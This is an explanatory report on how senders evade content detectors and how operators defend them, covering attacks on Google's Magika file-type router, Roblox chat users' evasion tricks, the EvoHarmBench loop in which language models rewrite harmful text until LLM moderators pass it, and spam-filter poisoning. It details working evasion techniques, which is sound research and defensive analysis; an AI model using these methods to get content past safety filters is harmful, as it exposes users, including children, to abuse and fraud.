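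The test shows that a malicious file could pass through the production service under these conditions, but not how much the attack on Magika contributed. Nasr and colleagues say that the correct scanner would otherwise catch such malware, but they don't report sending a copy that Magika labelled correctly. They had deliberately chosen a file that other antivirus programs missed, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too. Comparing several files, each sent with and without the changes aimed at Magika, would have shown how much those changes mattered.

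The extension rule is much cruder than a neural network, yet evading it forced the team to give up the file extension, which is useful to an attacker. A sender can easily remove an extension, but the recipient's computer often depends on it. An attacker gains less from evading a check when doing so also makes the file harder to use.

### Repairs that fell short

Google couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded, so the team looked for a private production model that would resist attacks built on the public one. They assumed an attacker who had Magika's design and training code, could collect similar files and knew how the defence worked, apart from any secret settings. Such an attacker could train substitute models for a transfer attack. To simulate this attacker, the team gathered 20 million files from VirusTotal and the code-sharing site GitHub.

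They started by retraining Magika. Training begins from random numbers, so a second run produces a model with different parameters. An attacker who had only one substitute model and changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time against this private model, compared with at least 90% against the public one. But an attacker can train several substitutes and search for a change that fools all of them, which is more likely to exploit a weakness that the private model shares than a quirk of one substitute. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became almost as effective as if the attacker had the private model's parameters.

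Changing the model's architecture (the number and size of its layers) further reduced the success of attacks from a single substitute. The attacker again responded by training more substitutes, this time with different architectures. This made attacks transfer more often, but couldn't guarantee success against a defender who also had plenty of computing power.

The team then changed which bytes the private model read. It still read 1,536 bytes, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. An attacker who altered a byte near the edge of a public segment might therefore change one that the private model never read. This helped considerably against an attacker who trained only one substitute model. But the number of sensible positions is limited, and an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions could raise the success rate above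 90%. It took less effort to send test files first, observe how the service classified them, and narrow down the positions before training.

These attacks could still take a lot of computing time. Magika's original training took almost seven days on a machine with one graphics card, so training 4,096 models as thoroughly would take that machine about 77 years. Attackers could shorten this by using many machines and by training each model for less time, since Magika became very accurate early in its training. Secret positions would probably deter a small-time spammer, but not an organisation with large computing resources.

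For adversarial training, the team trained a private model on files they had altered to fool the public one, changing up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes in each. The model resisted changes within that limit, but attacks that went beyond it soon succeeded almost every time. Raising the limit reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% with 10 bytes and to below 90% with 15. Even the drop to 97% triples the number of errors, and every error may send a file to the wrong scanner. Attackers can also train their own substitute models in the same way. The team did not pursue this defence further.

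Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) proposed the last of these approaches, which was meant to make the public model a poor guide to the private one. Their paper, *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied companies that keep a large model on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. In tests on 19 pairs of image classifiers, attackers who had the small version needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one.

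Attacks transfer well when two models have similar gradients, because a change that damages one model's answer then damages the other's too. Hong and colleagues proposed training the published model to be accurate while pointing its gradients in a different direction. In the version that Nasr's team used, training minimises

$$L(\theta_{\text{pub}},x,y)+\lambda\,\cos\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_{\text{pub}},x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta_{\text{priv}},x,y)\big)$$

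θ_pub and θ_priv are the parameters of the public and private models. The first term is the public model's ordinary loss. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and λ sets how heavily training penalises similarity.

Suppose the private model depends mostly on byte 40 and the public model mostly on byte 900. An attacker who studies the public model will change byte 900 and barely affect the private one. Hong and colleagues found that separating the models' gradients in this way made attacks transfer 50% to 80% less often. As long as the attacker trained no further models, it also helped with Magika, and it barely reduced the public model's accuracy. But an attacker can apply the same training method to the public model to produce many versions whose gradients are separated in different ways. A change that fooled all of these versions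 could fool the private model with far fewer bytes, as it could before the defense.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Most of these defences failed because an attacker could sample enough of the possible private models. The team therefore looked for a way to create far more possible models without making the task too hard to learn. They combined the secret preprocessing with a piece of AES, a widely used encryption standard.

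The private model takes the same kind of 1,536-byte input, divides it into 96 blocks of 16 bytes, and scrambles each block with a secret key before passing it to the neural network. Google trains the network on scrambled input from the start. The key doesn't change between files, so identical blocks always produce the same result. The network can therefore still learn which scrambled patterns are typical of a PDF. An attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the network's input.

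AES normally scrambles data in at least ten rounds, but this defence uses only one. A standard round spreads a change in one byte to four bytes of its block, and a second round spreads it to all sixteen. Each further round hides more from the attacker but destroys more of the patterns the model relies on. Accuracy fell significantly as the team added rounds, and it also fell when they used a mode of AES in which each block depends on the one before. Ordinary encryption avoids scrambling every block the same way because that leaves repeated patterns visible, but this model relies on those patterns.

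One round would be far too weak to protect a secret document from someone who could read the scrambled text. But Gmail's attackers don't see the scrambled bytes, and can at most observe what the service does with a file.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) had already used a key to transform a classifier's input, and its tests included attackers who trained substitute models with their own keys. Nasr's team tested Magika the same way, giving the attacker 512 substitutes, each with a different key, and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. With 50 changed bytes, the attack fooled the private model only 20% of the time. Just 13 changes had fooled the public model 90% of the time, even when the file had to keep working.

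Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, which is negligible next to the milliseconds Magika takes. Google deployed the defence in Gmail before the study came out, and Nasr and colleagues say none of their attacks still work against the service.

The team suspects that some of the remaining 20% reflects ordinary classification errors unrelated to the public model, because changing enough bytes at random also makes the protected model misclassify files. However, the attacker in this test had 512 substitutes, far fewer than the 4,096 in the largest test of secret byte positions. The results don't rule out that a larger collection would do better, although there are far too many possible keys to guess the right one by training more models.

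Nasr and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that start from the released model. Someone with the private parameters and the key could still calculate an effective change. An attacker who queried the protected model directly would also do better than one who relied on substitutes, though each query to Gmail requires sending a file. Changing 50 bytes is easy, and attackers can change more if they need to, but the defence is still useful because attacks limited to 50 changes usually fail.

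A leaked key would mean training a new model, because a network trained on input scrambled with one key doesn't work on input scrambled with another. Training might take a week for a model as small as Magika, but it would be much more expensive for a large language model.

It is also unclear whether the method would work for other detectors. The team believes it works here because file types differ so much that their patterns survive scrambling. A detector that distinguishes a threat from a joke, or an ordinary photograph from a prohibited one, depends on subtler differences and might lose too much accuracy.

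A service can also reduce its dependence on the router. Koch and colleagues suggest either quarantining polyglots or sending them to a scanner for each format they contain. The same rule could apply whenever the extension, the traditional tools and Magika indicate different file types. An attacker would then have to make every method misidentify a file to keep it away from the right scanner. Sending every attachment to every scanner would take too much computing, but only a small share of attachments should produce conflicting results. Nasr and colleagues did not test this kind of routing, so it is unknown how much computing it would take in Gmail or how much it would help.

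### What open release cost and gained

Google published Magika in February 2024 to help other developers identify files and give researchers a reliable tool. By that measure it succeeded. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month. VirusTotal runs Magika on every file it receives, and outside contributors have sent in more than a hundred problem reports and proposed changes. Other researchers can measure their work against it. For example, *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) presents a competing tool for text files and treats Magika as the state of the art.

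The cost is harder to measure. Hong and colleagues define it as the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the published model and without it:

$$\text{cost of release}=\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{model published})-\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{model not published})$$

By this definition, openness accounts for only part of the 90% success rate, because some attacks would have succeeded anyway. The retraining test gives a rough idea of the difference. An attacker who changed ten bytes succeeded almost every time with Gmail's exact parameters and 35% of the time with one home-made substitute, but could close much of the gap by training more substitutes. Publishing the parameters saved attackers a good deal of computation, but they could have gained much of the same ability without them. However, the substitutes also relied on Magika's published design, and the study has no comparable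 test of an attacker who had no help from the release.

Secrecy alone had not protected Gmail before. In a 2012 study, Jana and Shmatikov also tried their altered files on Gmail without knowing which antivirus scanner it used, and three of the attacks got through. They called secrecy about how a scanner processes files "a weak defense". The protection in the keyed version of Magika depends on a secret key, so Google can publish the method.

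Nasr and colleagues also argue that open release lets security researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their own study is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Google could have run it on an unreleased model. All of its authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and Magika's creators supplied the test files. Publishing the study did let other companies learn from the results, though, and the team released its defence code but withheld its attack code.

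Google could have avoided much of the security risk without giving up the main benefits of releasing Magika. Developers download Magika because it is accurate, and it would be just as useful to them if Gmail ran a different model. The tests showed that a retrained private version would not have stopped a determined attacker, but it would have made the attack harder from the start. The keyed version now offers much stronger protection and is almost as fast.

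That repair protects Google's own service. If another company uses the public model to route files to malware scanners, attackers still have its exact parameters, as they once had Gmail's. To apply the published defence, the company must choose its own key and train its own model, but Google can't share its proprietary training data. Nasr and colleagues promise guidance on collecting similar files instead, so each company would have to collect millions of files before it could copy the repair.

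## How senders adapt and detectors are retrained

Nasr's team could study an exact copy of Gmail's file-type model before sending anything. Most senders can't, but they can see whether a message got through and try again if it didn't. On Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, a filter checks each chat message and replaces prohibited text with hash marks within milliseconds. The sender sees the hash marks, rewords the message and sends it again.

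The operator also learns from this exchange, but more slowly. *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale* (Roblox, 2025) describes one company's process. Roblox collects examples from user reports, appeals and its own testing, and people and language models label them. Engineers retrain the model on some of the labelled examples, test it on the rest and release the new version. Some senders then find that their usual wording no longer works and look for a replacement.

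### What repeated attempts are worth

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of 20% of getting past a filter, a sender who tries five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Resending the same text doesn't help if the filter always classifies it the same way. A sender who works out which word caused the block does better than the formula predicts, because each new attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. Even without such learning, trying three layouts from a fixed list was enough to reach 100% evasion on some systems in the test of scattered toxic words.

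Account penalties lower the figure by preventing later attempts. The table compares three senders who each try up to five times. In the last column, half of all blocks lead to a suspension, and a suspended sender doesn't come back.

| Sender | Chance on each attempt | Success within five, no penalties | Success within five, with suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends the same text | 20%, then 0% | 20% | 20% |
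| Tries unrelated variants | 20% every time | 67% | 33% |
| Learns from each block | 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 93% | 40% |

Suspensions most hurt senders who are still learning to evade the detector, because few of them keep their account long enough to use what they learn. But this depends on suspended senders staying away, and many return.

*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two field experiments on Roblox with about 774,000 users aged 13 or over. In the first, users received either a one-hour or a one-day suspension for their first violation in a month. In the one-hour group, 27% broke the rules again before the experiment ended, and the one-day suspension reduced that rate by 6.7%, to about 25%. In the second, a three-day suspension for a second violation reduced reoffending by 8.1% compared with a one-day suspension, from 47% to about 43%. Three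 weeks after the suspensions began, the reductions had shrunk to 3.1% and 4.6%. Longer suspensions had the most effect on people who had never broken the rules before and the least on frequent offenders, who presumably have the most practice at evasion.

The experiments also showed how easily users get around a suspension. After the short suspension ended, users still serving the long one should not have been able to reoffend, but their reoffending was only 33% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. Gleason and colleagues, who treated all of a person's known accounts as one user, concluded that people were probably switching accounts.

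The study could count only the violations that Roblox detected, so a user who returned and evaded the filter would look reformed. The same problem affects Roblox's report that warnings and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5%, because users who learn to avoid the filter also have fewer messages filtered. A 6% fall in penalties from abuse reports is better evidence that behaviour improved, because those reports come from other users.

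### Two million messages from Roblox

Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied real users as they adapted. Roblox offers no tool for downloading chat, and messages soon disappear from the screen, so the researchers recorded the chat window as video and converted it to text with OCR. They covered four popular games, each in one version for ages 9 and over and another for 13 and over. They obtained 2,040,839 messages by 105,214 users from 336 hours of footage recorded in 2024 and 2025. (The paper also says they recorded each of the eight versions continuously for seven days, which would total 1,344 hours.) In a hand-transcribed sample, OCR recovered 92% of the messages.

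The researchers divided the transcripts into blocks of 50 messages, because a question such as "how old are you?" may be harmless or alarming depending on the messages around it. Two annotators labelled 2,000 randomly chosen blocks, and the researchers used those labels to compare four language models that they could run on their own computers, which kept the children's messages away from outside companies. The best model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the blocks that the annotators considered unsafe, but only about 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe.

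The researchers then ran the model on the full collection and read a selection of the blocks it had confidently labelled unsafe, continuing in each category until they stopped finding new kinds of violation. They reviewed 440 blocks and confirmed 322 as unsafe. These included bullying, racial abuse, sexual role-play, threats, talk of self-harm, attempts to move a conversation to another service, and grooming, in which someone builds a child's trust to exploit them. In one conversation, two users went from friendly remarks to discussing an address and meeting that day. The filter masked one message, but the others were visible and made the intention clear.

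Many of those messages would look innocent on their own. A filter that judges each message separately can't catch a plan that emerges over twenty messages, however well it handles altered spelling.

To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages, before concluding that they were no longer finding new techniques. Users most often responded to a block by spreading the content over several lines. After the filter masked one user's request for a phone number, the user sent the key word again in two pieces, and both appeared. Others wrote masked digits as words, changed the spelling, swapped letters for symbols or used abbreviations that other players would recognise. Some users openly tested the filter. When it blocked the name of another chat service, one user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and then described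 the name in parts.

These examples show that people make the kinds of changes described in earlier sections within moments of a block, but not how many people respond this way. The researchers chose users with at least seven masked messages, which favours persistent users, and didn't count how many filtered users gave up. The recording also moved to a new server every hour, so they mostly saw short stretches of a person's chat and could not follow changes over weeks. Some apparent evasion may be accidental misspelling, since many players are children, or the result of OCR software misreading letters.

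Kaushik and colleagues found that a small group of users produced most of the masked messages. They inferred that Roblox judges messages largely without considering the sender's record. A recording of the chat window can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether a user was later warned or suspended.

### Why the audit has no miss rate

The filter's miss rate is 100% minus its recall. Calculating it requires the number of prohibited messages that passed and the number that the filter blocked, and the audit provides neither. The filter masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3% of the total, but the recordings don't show the text under the hash marks, and some of it was presumably harmless. The number of prohibited messages that passed is unknown because the labels apply to blocks of 50 messages, so a block with one insult counts the same as a block with thirty. The Twitch auditors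 could calculate recall because they had sent every comment themselves and knew its label. Researchers could not reasonably do the same here, because they would have had to post sexual messages in games full of children.

Kaushik and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound because their model missed 29% of the unsafe blocks in the hand-labelled sample. Their count of violations confirmed by reading is a lower bound, but their count of the thousands of blocks labelled only by the model may not be, because it includes false alarms. Of the 80 blocks reviewed for sexual content, 41 were harmless.

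The random sample is a better guide to the scale of the problem. Of the 1,967 blocks left after the researchers removed conversations in other languages, annotators had labelled 287 (15%) unsafe. But the definition of "unsafe" may be broad. In their instructions for the language model, the researchers classed mild words such as "damn" as clearly unsafe, along with any talk of being gay or lesbian. A parent might agree about some of these cases and strongly disagree about others, and Roblox's rules may differ from both the parent's view and the researchers'.

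Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* covered the audit without a reply from Roblox, and the researchers were still disclosing their findings to the company when they wrote the paper. Roblox (2025) had earlier responded to a lawsuit by Louisiana's attorney general by saying that "bad actors adapt to evade detection" and that it was continuously working to block their efforts.

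The filter has also changed since the recordings. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (March 2026) describes a system with three parts. Rules can block new content within minutes of a real-world event. Small specialised models check ordinary messages and pass uncertain cases to a much larger model that can consider more context. As with TikTok's router, a message the small models confidently accept never reaches the larger model. The company reports that the new system is better at recognising letters replaced by symbols, and that missed attempts to share or request personal information have fallen by a factor of 20, but it gives no rate from before or after the change.

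In November, Al Shouk (2026) reported in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that the platform could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English. If that figure and the twentyfold improvement described the same measure, the older filter would have missed at least 40% of such attempts. The two figures may not be comparable, though, and neither covers grooming or harassment. The title also suggests that the improvements have reached users unevenly.

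### A program that rewrites until it passes

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, automated the sender's half of the loop. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, started with 5,002 texts that users had reported after they got past the filters of Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The texts covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that draws people away from the platform. Five professional moderators annotated each text's meaning and the trick it used. The researchers then sorted the texts into 229 groups with similar content and tricks.

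The program works on a whole group at once. It begins with a written strategy for disguising the texts, and each round has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every text in the group according to the strategy.
2. The moderator under test blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model reads the original and the rewrite together and scores how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
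4. A third model studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which the program keeps only if it improves the group's score.

For a group *X* of texts and a strategy *s*, the score is

$$\text{Score}(s;X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} b_x\,c_x$$

where *b*ₓ is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and *c*ₓ is the comparison model's score from 0 to 1. This stops the program from succeeding by making the text meaningless. In the final results, a rewrite counts as a success only if it passes and *c*ₓ is at least 0.5.

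The table gives the results for the seven strongest moderators, all general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. The first column is the share of original texts that each one missed, and the second is the share of texts that passed in readable form after 12 rounds.

| Moderator | Original texts missed | Readable rewrites that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
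| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The second column includes texts that the moderator would have missed anyway. Even if all of those passed again, the average implies that the program also got at least 68% of the originally caught texts through, which is closer to the usual attack success rate. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category, averaging 62.5%, and pornography was the easiest, averaging 91.7%.

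The original texts were already disguised and had gotten past a real filter, so 38.4% is not an estimate of what these models would miss in ordinary traffic. The benchmark also contains no harmless texts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. For at least one category, the models were instructed to let a text through when the evidence was insufficient.

The program had better feedback than most senders because it received the moderator's reason for each decision, while a user on a platform may see only that a message disappeared. The three leading American models missed 32% to 37% of the original texts. When the researchers took rewrites developed against one of these models and tested them unchanged on another, 49% to 55% got past it. Developing rewrites against one moderator therefore helped against the others, but much less than developing them against the real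 target.

The readability rule is a weaker test than the ones on human readers in the study of scattered toxic words, because the comparison model is given the original text with the rewrite and can check for the same meaning. Jian and colleagues asked people to check 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. People found that the harmful meaning survived in 84% of the rewrites the model had accepted as readable and 77% of those it had rejected, so the score probably understates how often the meaning survived. But the annotators were judging whether a rewrite preserved a particular meaning, which is easier than noticing that meaning while scrolling past.

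The choice of rewriting model made a larger difference than the choice of moderator. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the rewriting, comparison and strategy steps, partly because it was less likely than other models to refuse. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded with 73.0% of the texts, compared with 39.9% for Qwen3-32B and 12.3% for GPT-5.5 in the same roles. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the texts before any rewriting, so a sender would have gained almost nothing by using Qwen3-32B and would have done much better sending the original texts than using GPT-5.5.

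GPT-5.5's low figure mostly reflects its safety training. It responded to 79% of the requests by refusing, adding warnings or writing a version that complied with the rules. A sender can avoid this by choosing a less restricted model. The comparison also used a different model to judge readability, so a stricter judge may account for part of the gap.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests. A newer moderator may detect more disguises, but a newer rewriting model may produce better ones. Finding out which improvement matters more would require rerunning the benchmark with newer models in both roles.

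### Vocabulary that won't stay still

Normalisation can restore a misspelled word, but it doesn't help with coded vocabulary. A community may invent a new word or give an ordinary one a second meaning. The spelling doesn't reveal that meaning, so the detector has to learn it from examples of use.

Ordinary words make the best codes because blocking them also blocks many innocent messages. Suppose a word appears in 1,000 messages a day, and 50 of them use it as a coded offer of drugs. A rule that blocks the word catches all 50 offers and 950 innocent messages, a precision of 5%. The sellers soon notice and choose another word. The rule then catches only innocent messages, but it may stay in place because the operator still sees it blocking many messages. Spammers' good words went through a similar cycle in the simulations by Dalvi and colleagues.

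Changes of this kind are one cause of drift, in which the content a detector receives gradually stops resembling its training data. Drift also happens without evasion, as news events, games and memes introduce new words. Roblox says that its young users constantly bring both new slang and new ways of avoiding moderation. Drift from evasion is more difficult to handle because each new or improved detector gives senders a reason to abandon the wording it catches.

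Retraining on past violations may therefore do little against the next round of changes. To test this, Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 labelled texts from a working moderation platform. With this training, the rewriting program's success rate after 12 rounds fell only from 92.2% to 89.1% against Qwen3-4B, and rose slightly against Qwen3-8B (from 91.2% to 91.4%) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (from 90.6% to 92.5%). A larger training set might have helped more, but none of the 5,000 texts came from the rewriting program, so the models could not learn its particular tricks. A platform faces the same problem when senders change their methods after each release.

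### Labels that arrive late or never

A detector can learn a new code word only after somebody has recognised and labelled it. Suppose a group adopts one on Monday. A user first reports it on Thursday, reviewers agree on its meaning the following Monday, and a retrained model goes into use a week later, so the word works for two weeks. During the first week, the pipeline logged every message containing it as allowed. If engineers use those logs as examples of harmless content, they train the next model to treat the code word as harmless.

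Because training a model takes time, Roblox is exploring having AI write blocking rules directly from user reports. These rules could take effect much sooner, but people would have less time to check the reports behind them.

Problems with how new training examples are selected are harder to fix than delay. Roblox draws these examples from several sources, each of which reveals some kinds of mistakes better than others.

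| Source of examples | Mistakes it tends to reveal | Mistakes it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Permitted content that the detector blocked | Prohibited content that passed |
| User reports | Abuse that the recipient recognises and objects to | Grooming that the child experiences as friendship |
| Cases where the model was uncertain | Errors near the threshold | Confident errors |
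| Simulated attacks and synthetic examples | Tricks that staff or a language model can think of | Slang that users have only just invented |

A model retrained on these sources may improve only on the mistakes people already notice. An evaluation set drawn from the same sources would not show the problem. Roblox warns that a model can do well on an evaluation set that is too easy and then "break in production".

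Reviewing a random sample of all messages would avoid this selection, but prohibited content can be too rare for that to be practical. Roblox says that its systems detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content uploaded during most of 2024. At that rate, reviewers would find about one violation in every 10,000 random items. The rate depends heavily on what the company counts. Kaushik and colleagues found masked text in 4.3% of chat messages, although they recorded only four games and Roblox's figure covers every kind of content.

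Reviewers also have to agree with each other. Roblox sends the same examples to several reviewers and considers a policy clear enough to apply consistently if their labels agree at least 80% of the time. Agreement on new slang will often be lower, because reviewers outside the group that invented it have to guess what it means.

### Tests that let the model see the future

Researchers commonly test a detector by shuffling their labelled examples and setting some aside for the test. This gives a fair estimate if the content never changes. When it does change, shuffling lets the model train on messages newer than some of the ones it is tested on, which a detector in real use could not do.

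If a spam campaign sends 100 nearly identical messages in June, a random split that keeps 80% of the data for training will put about 80 of them in the training set and 20 in the test set. The model recognises the 20 easily because it was trained on near-copies of them. If researchers instead train the model on data through May and test it on data from June, it has to recognise the campaign without having been trained on it, as it would in use.

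In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) examined this problem in detectors of malicious Android apps, some of which had published F1 scores as high as 0.99. They tested three detectors from earlier research on about 129,000 apps spanning three years. The detectors performed substantially worse when they were trained only on apps older than the ones they were tested on, which showed that the earlier results were inflated.

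One proposal for testing malicious-app detectors realistically has three rules. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set. The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, because otherwise a model can score well by learning to distinguish old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic proportion of malicious apps.

They also proposed reporting performance over time instead of a single score. If *f*(*k*) is the detector's F1 in the *k*th of *N* test periods, the area under time is

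$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}$$

A detector that scores 0.90 in its first month and 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in the next four has an AUT of 0.70. A test that covered only the first month would have given 0.90. An operator can also use the monthly scores to decide how often to retrain. If 0.70 is the lowest acceptable score, this detector needs retraining after three months.

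Chat slang and Android software change at different speeds, so the size of the effect in one is a poor guide to its size in the other, but a random split has the same flaw in both. Testing by date does not remove the sender's advantage either, because senders wrote the later test messages to evade the detector running at the time, not the new one.

### Poisoning the training data

Retraining also gives senders a way to influence the detector. In a poisoning attack, a sender adds messages to the training data so that the retrained detector makes mistakes that benefit the sender.

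Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how an attacker can corrupt the training of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from a user's labelled mail. The attacker sends emails that contain a huge number of ordinary words, up to an entire dictionary. When the user correctly marks these emails as spam, the filter learns to treat the words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

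A simple naive Bayes filter shows why an attacker needs so few messages. SpamBayes combines the evidence from words differently, but it also learns from how often they appear in each kind of mail. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "quarterly" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. The word is ten times as common in legitimate mail, so it adds log(0.1), or −2.3, to a message's spam score. The attacker then adds 100 dictionary emails to the spam. The word now appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, about twice the rate in legitimate mail, and adds +0.7. Ten such words in a business email now add +7 instead of −23. The scores of common words such as "the" barely change, but the rarer words that had identified legitimate mail now count as evidence of spam.

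Checking the labels would not stop this attack, because every label is correct. Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring how each new training message affects the filter's performance on other mail and leaving out any that make it worse. They also described a focused version meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include, and the user's filter learns to reject the bid.

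Both versions cause false positives. A spammer who wants mail delivered needs false negatives instead, and can try to cause them by reporting spam as legitimate from accounts they control. On a social platform, a group can also report an opponent's permitted posts as abuse. In both cases the labels are false, so careful review can catch them before they reach the training set. In the suspension experiments on Roblox, classifiers and human moderators reviewed user reports before anyone received a penalty.

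The risk is greater when a report takes effect without that review. Roblox says its reporting system extends its moderation team to tens of millions of users, and about 15% of eligible reports now include a picture of the scene with the problem marked. Roblox doesn't say how many reports are malicious. If AI writes blocking rules directly from reports, a coordinated group might be able to get a harmless word blocked within hours. Requiring reports from many unconnected accounts would make this harder, but would also delay the response to a new code word that only a few people have noticed.

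## Why the filter cannot simply be made stricter

If people keep evading a detector, its operator can lower the threshold for flagging messages and accept more false positives. But almost everything people send is innocent, so even a very low error rate means wrongly flagging a great many messages. Other ways of making a detector harder to evade can also increase its mistakes on ordinary content. Adversarial training, for example, made Gmail's file-type model less accurate on unaltered files.

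### One violation in a thousand

Suppose a service carries one billion messages a day, of which 0.1%, or one million, are prohibited. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of innocent messages. It catches 950,000 prohibited messages along with 9.99 million innocent ones, so its precision is only about 8.7%. If π is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

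$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

In the table, recall stays at 95% while the false positive rate falls. The last column assumes a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flagged message and works eight hours without a break, which comes to 960 messages a day.

| False positive rate | Innocent messages flagged per day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990,000 | 8.7% | 11,400 |
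| 0.1% | 999,000 | 48.7% | 2,030 |
| 0.01% | 99,900 | 90.5% | 1,090 |
| 1 in 250,000 (Microsoft's target for mail) | 3,996 | 99.6% | 990 |

In a laboratory test where half the messages were prohibited, the detector in the top row would have a precision of 99%.

A prevalence of 0.1% is realistic for a single kind of violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 0.15% to 0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in late 2025, and 0.09% to 0.11% for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram. These figures cover content left up after Meta's enforcement, so the share among everything people tried to post was presumably higher. But a large service looks for many kinds of violation at once, and ten detectors that each flag a different 0.1% of innocent messages will together flag 1%.

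As a filter gets stricter, it flags more innocent messages for each additional prohibited one it catches. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, a million of them prohibited. Suppose also that a cautious threshold catches 80% of the prohibited messages and flags 0.01% of the innocent ones, while a stricter threshold catches 95% and flags 0.1%. Switching to the stricter threshold catches 150,000 more prohibited messages a day but flags about 900,000 more innocent ones, or six for each additional catch.

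A stricter filter may catch few additional skilled evaders. Lowering the threshold first catches messages that scored just below the old one, while well-disguised messages score like ordinary posts.

### Review queues and appeals

Human review reduces the damage, but reviewers make mistakes too. If they check every flagged message and judge 95% correctly, then in the 1% case they will confirm 902,500 real violations a day, along with 499,500 innocent messages. More than a third of the messages they confirm as violations would be innocent.

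A second automated check can shrink the queue first. If it is as accurate as the first check and their mistakes are unrelated, it reduces the 9.99 million innocent messages to 99,900 and keeps 902,500 of the prohibited ones. But two detectors trained on similar labels will often make the same mistakes, so the second will remove fewer false positives than this.

The service could also act on every flag and let people appeal. If one in twenty wrongly blocked senders appealed, it would receive about 500,000 valid appeals a day at a 1% false positive rate, and 50,000 at 0.1%. People who had sent prohibited content could appeal as well. The wrongly blocked senders who didn't appeal would stay blocked, and the service would probably never learn of those mistakes.

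According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. Mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of all content, but people produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a news digest, puts the mistakes at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. If that is right, Meta wrongly removed about 570,000 items a day. None of these figures shows how many violations Meta missed.

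They also come from a period when Meta had deliberately loosened its filters. In January 2025 the company said that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. It said it would rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* says that enforcement mistakes in the United States then fell by half, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation barely changed.

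This suggests that much of the earlier strictness had achieved little. But removing fewer posts leads to fewer mistaken removals even if the detectors are no more accurate, and if a platform waits for reports, somebody has to see the abuse first. By the third quarter, measured prevalence had risen for bullying on Facebook and for nudity and violent content on both platforms. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label its samples, and outsiders cannot separate that effect from a real increase.

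Meta also began using language models to remove items from the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for difficult cases, but it adds another point at which a well-disguised post can escape human review.

### Which innocent posts get flagged

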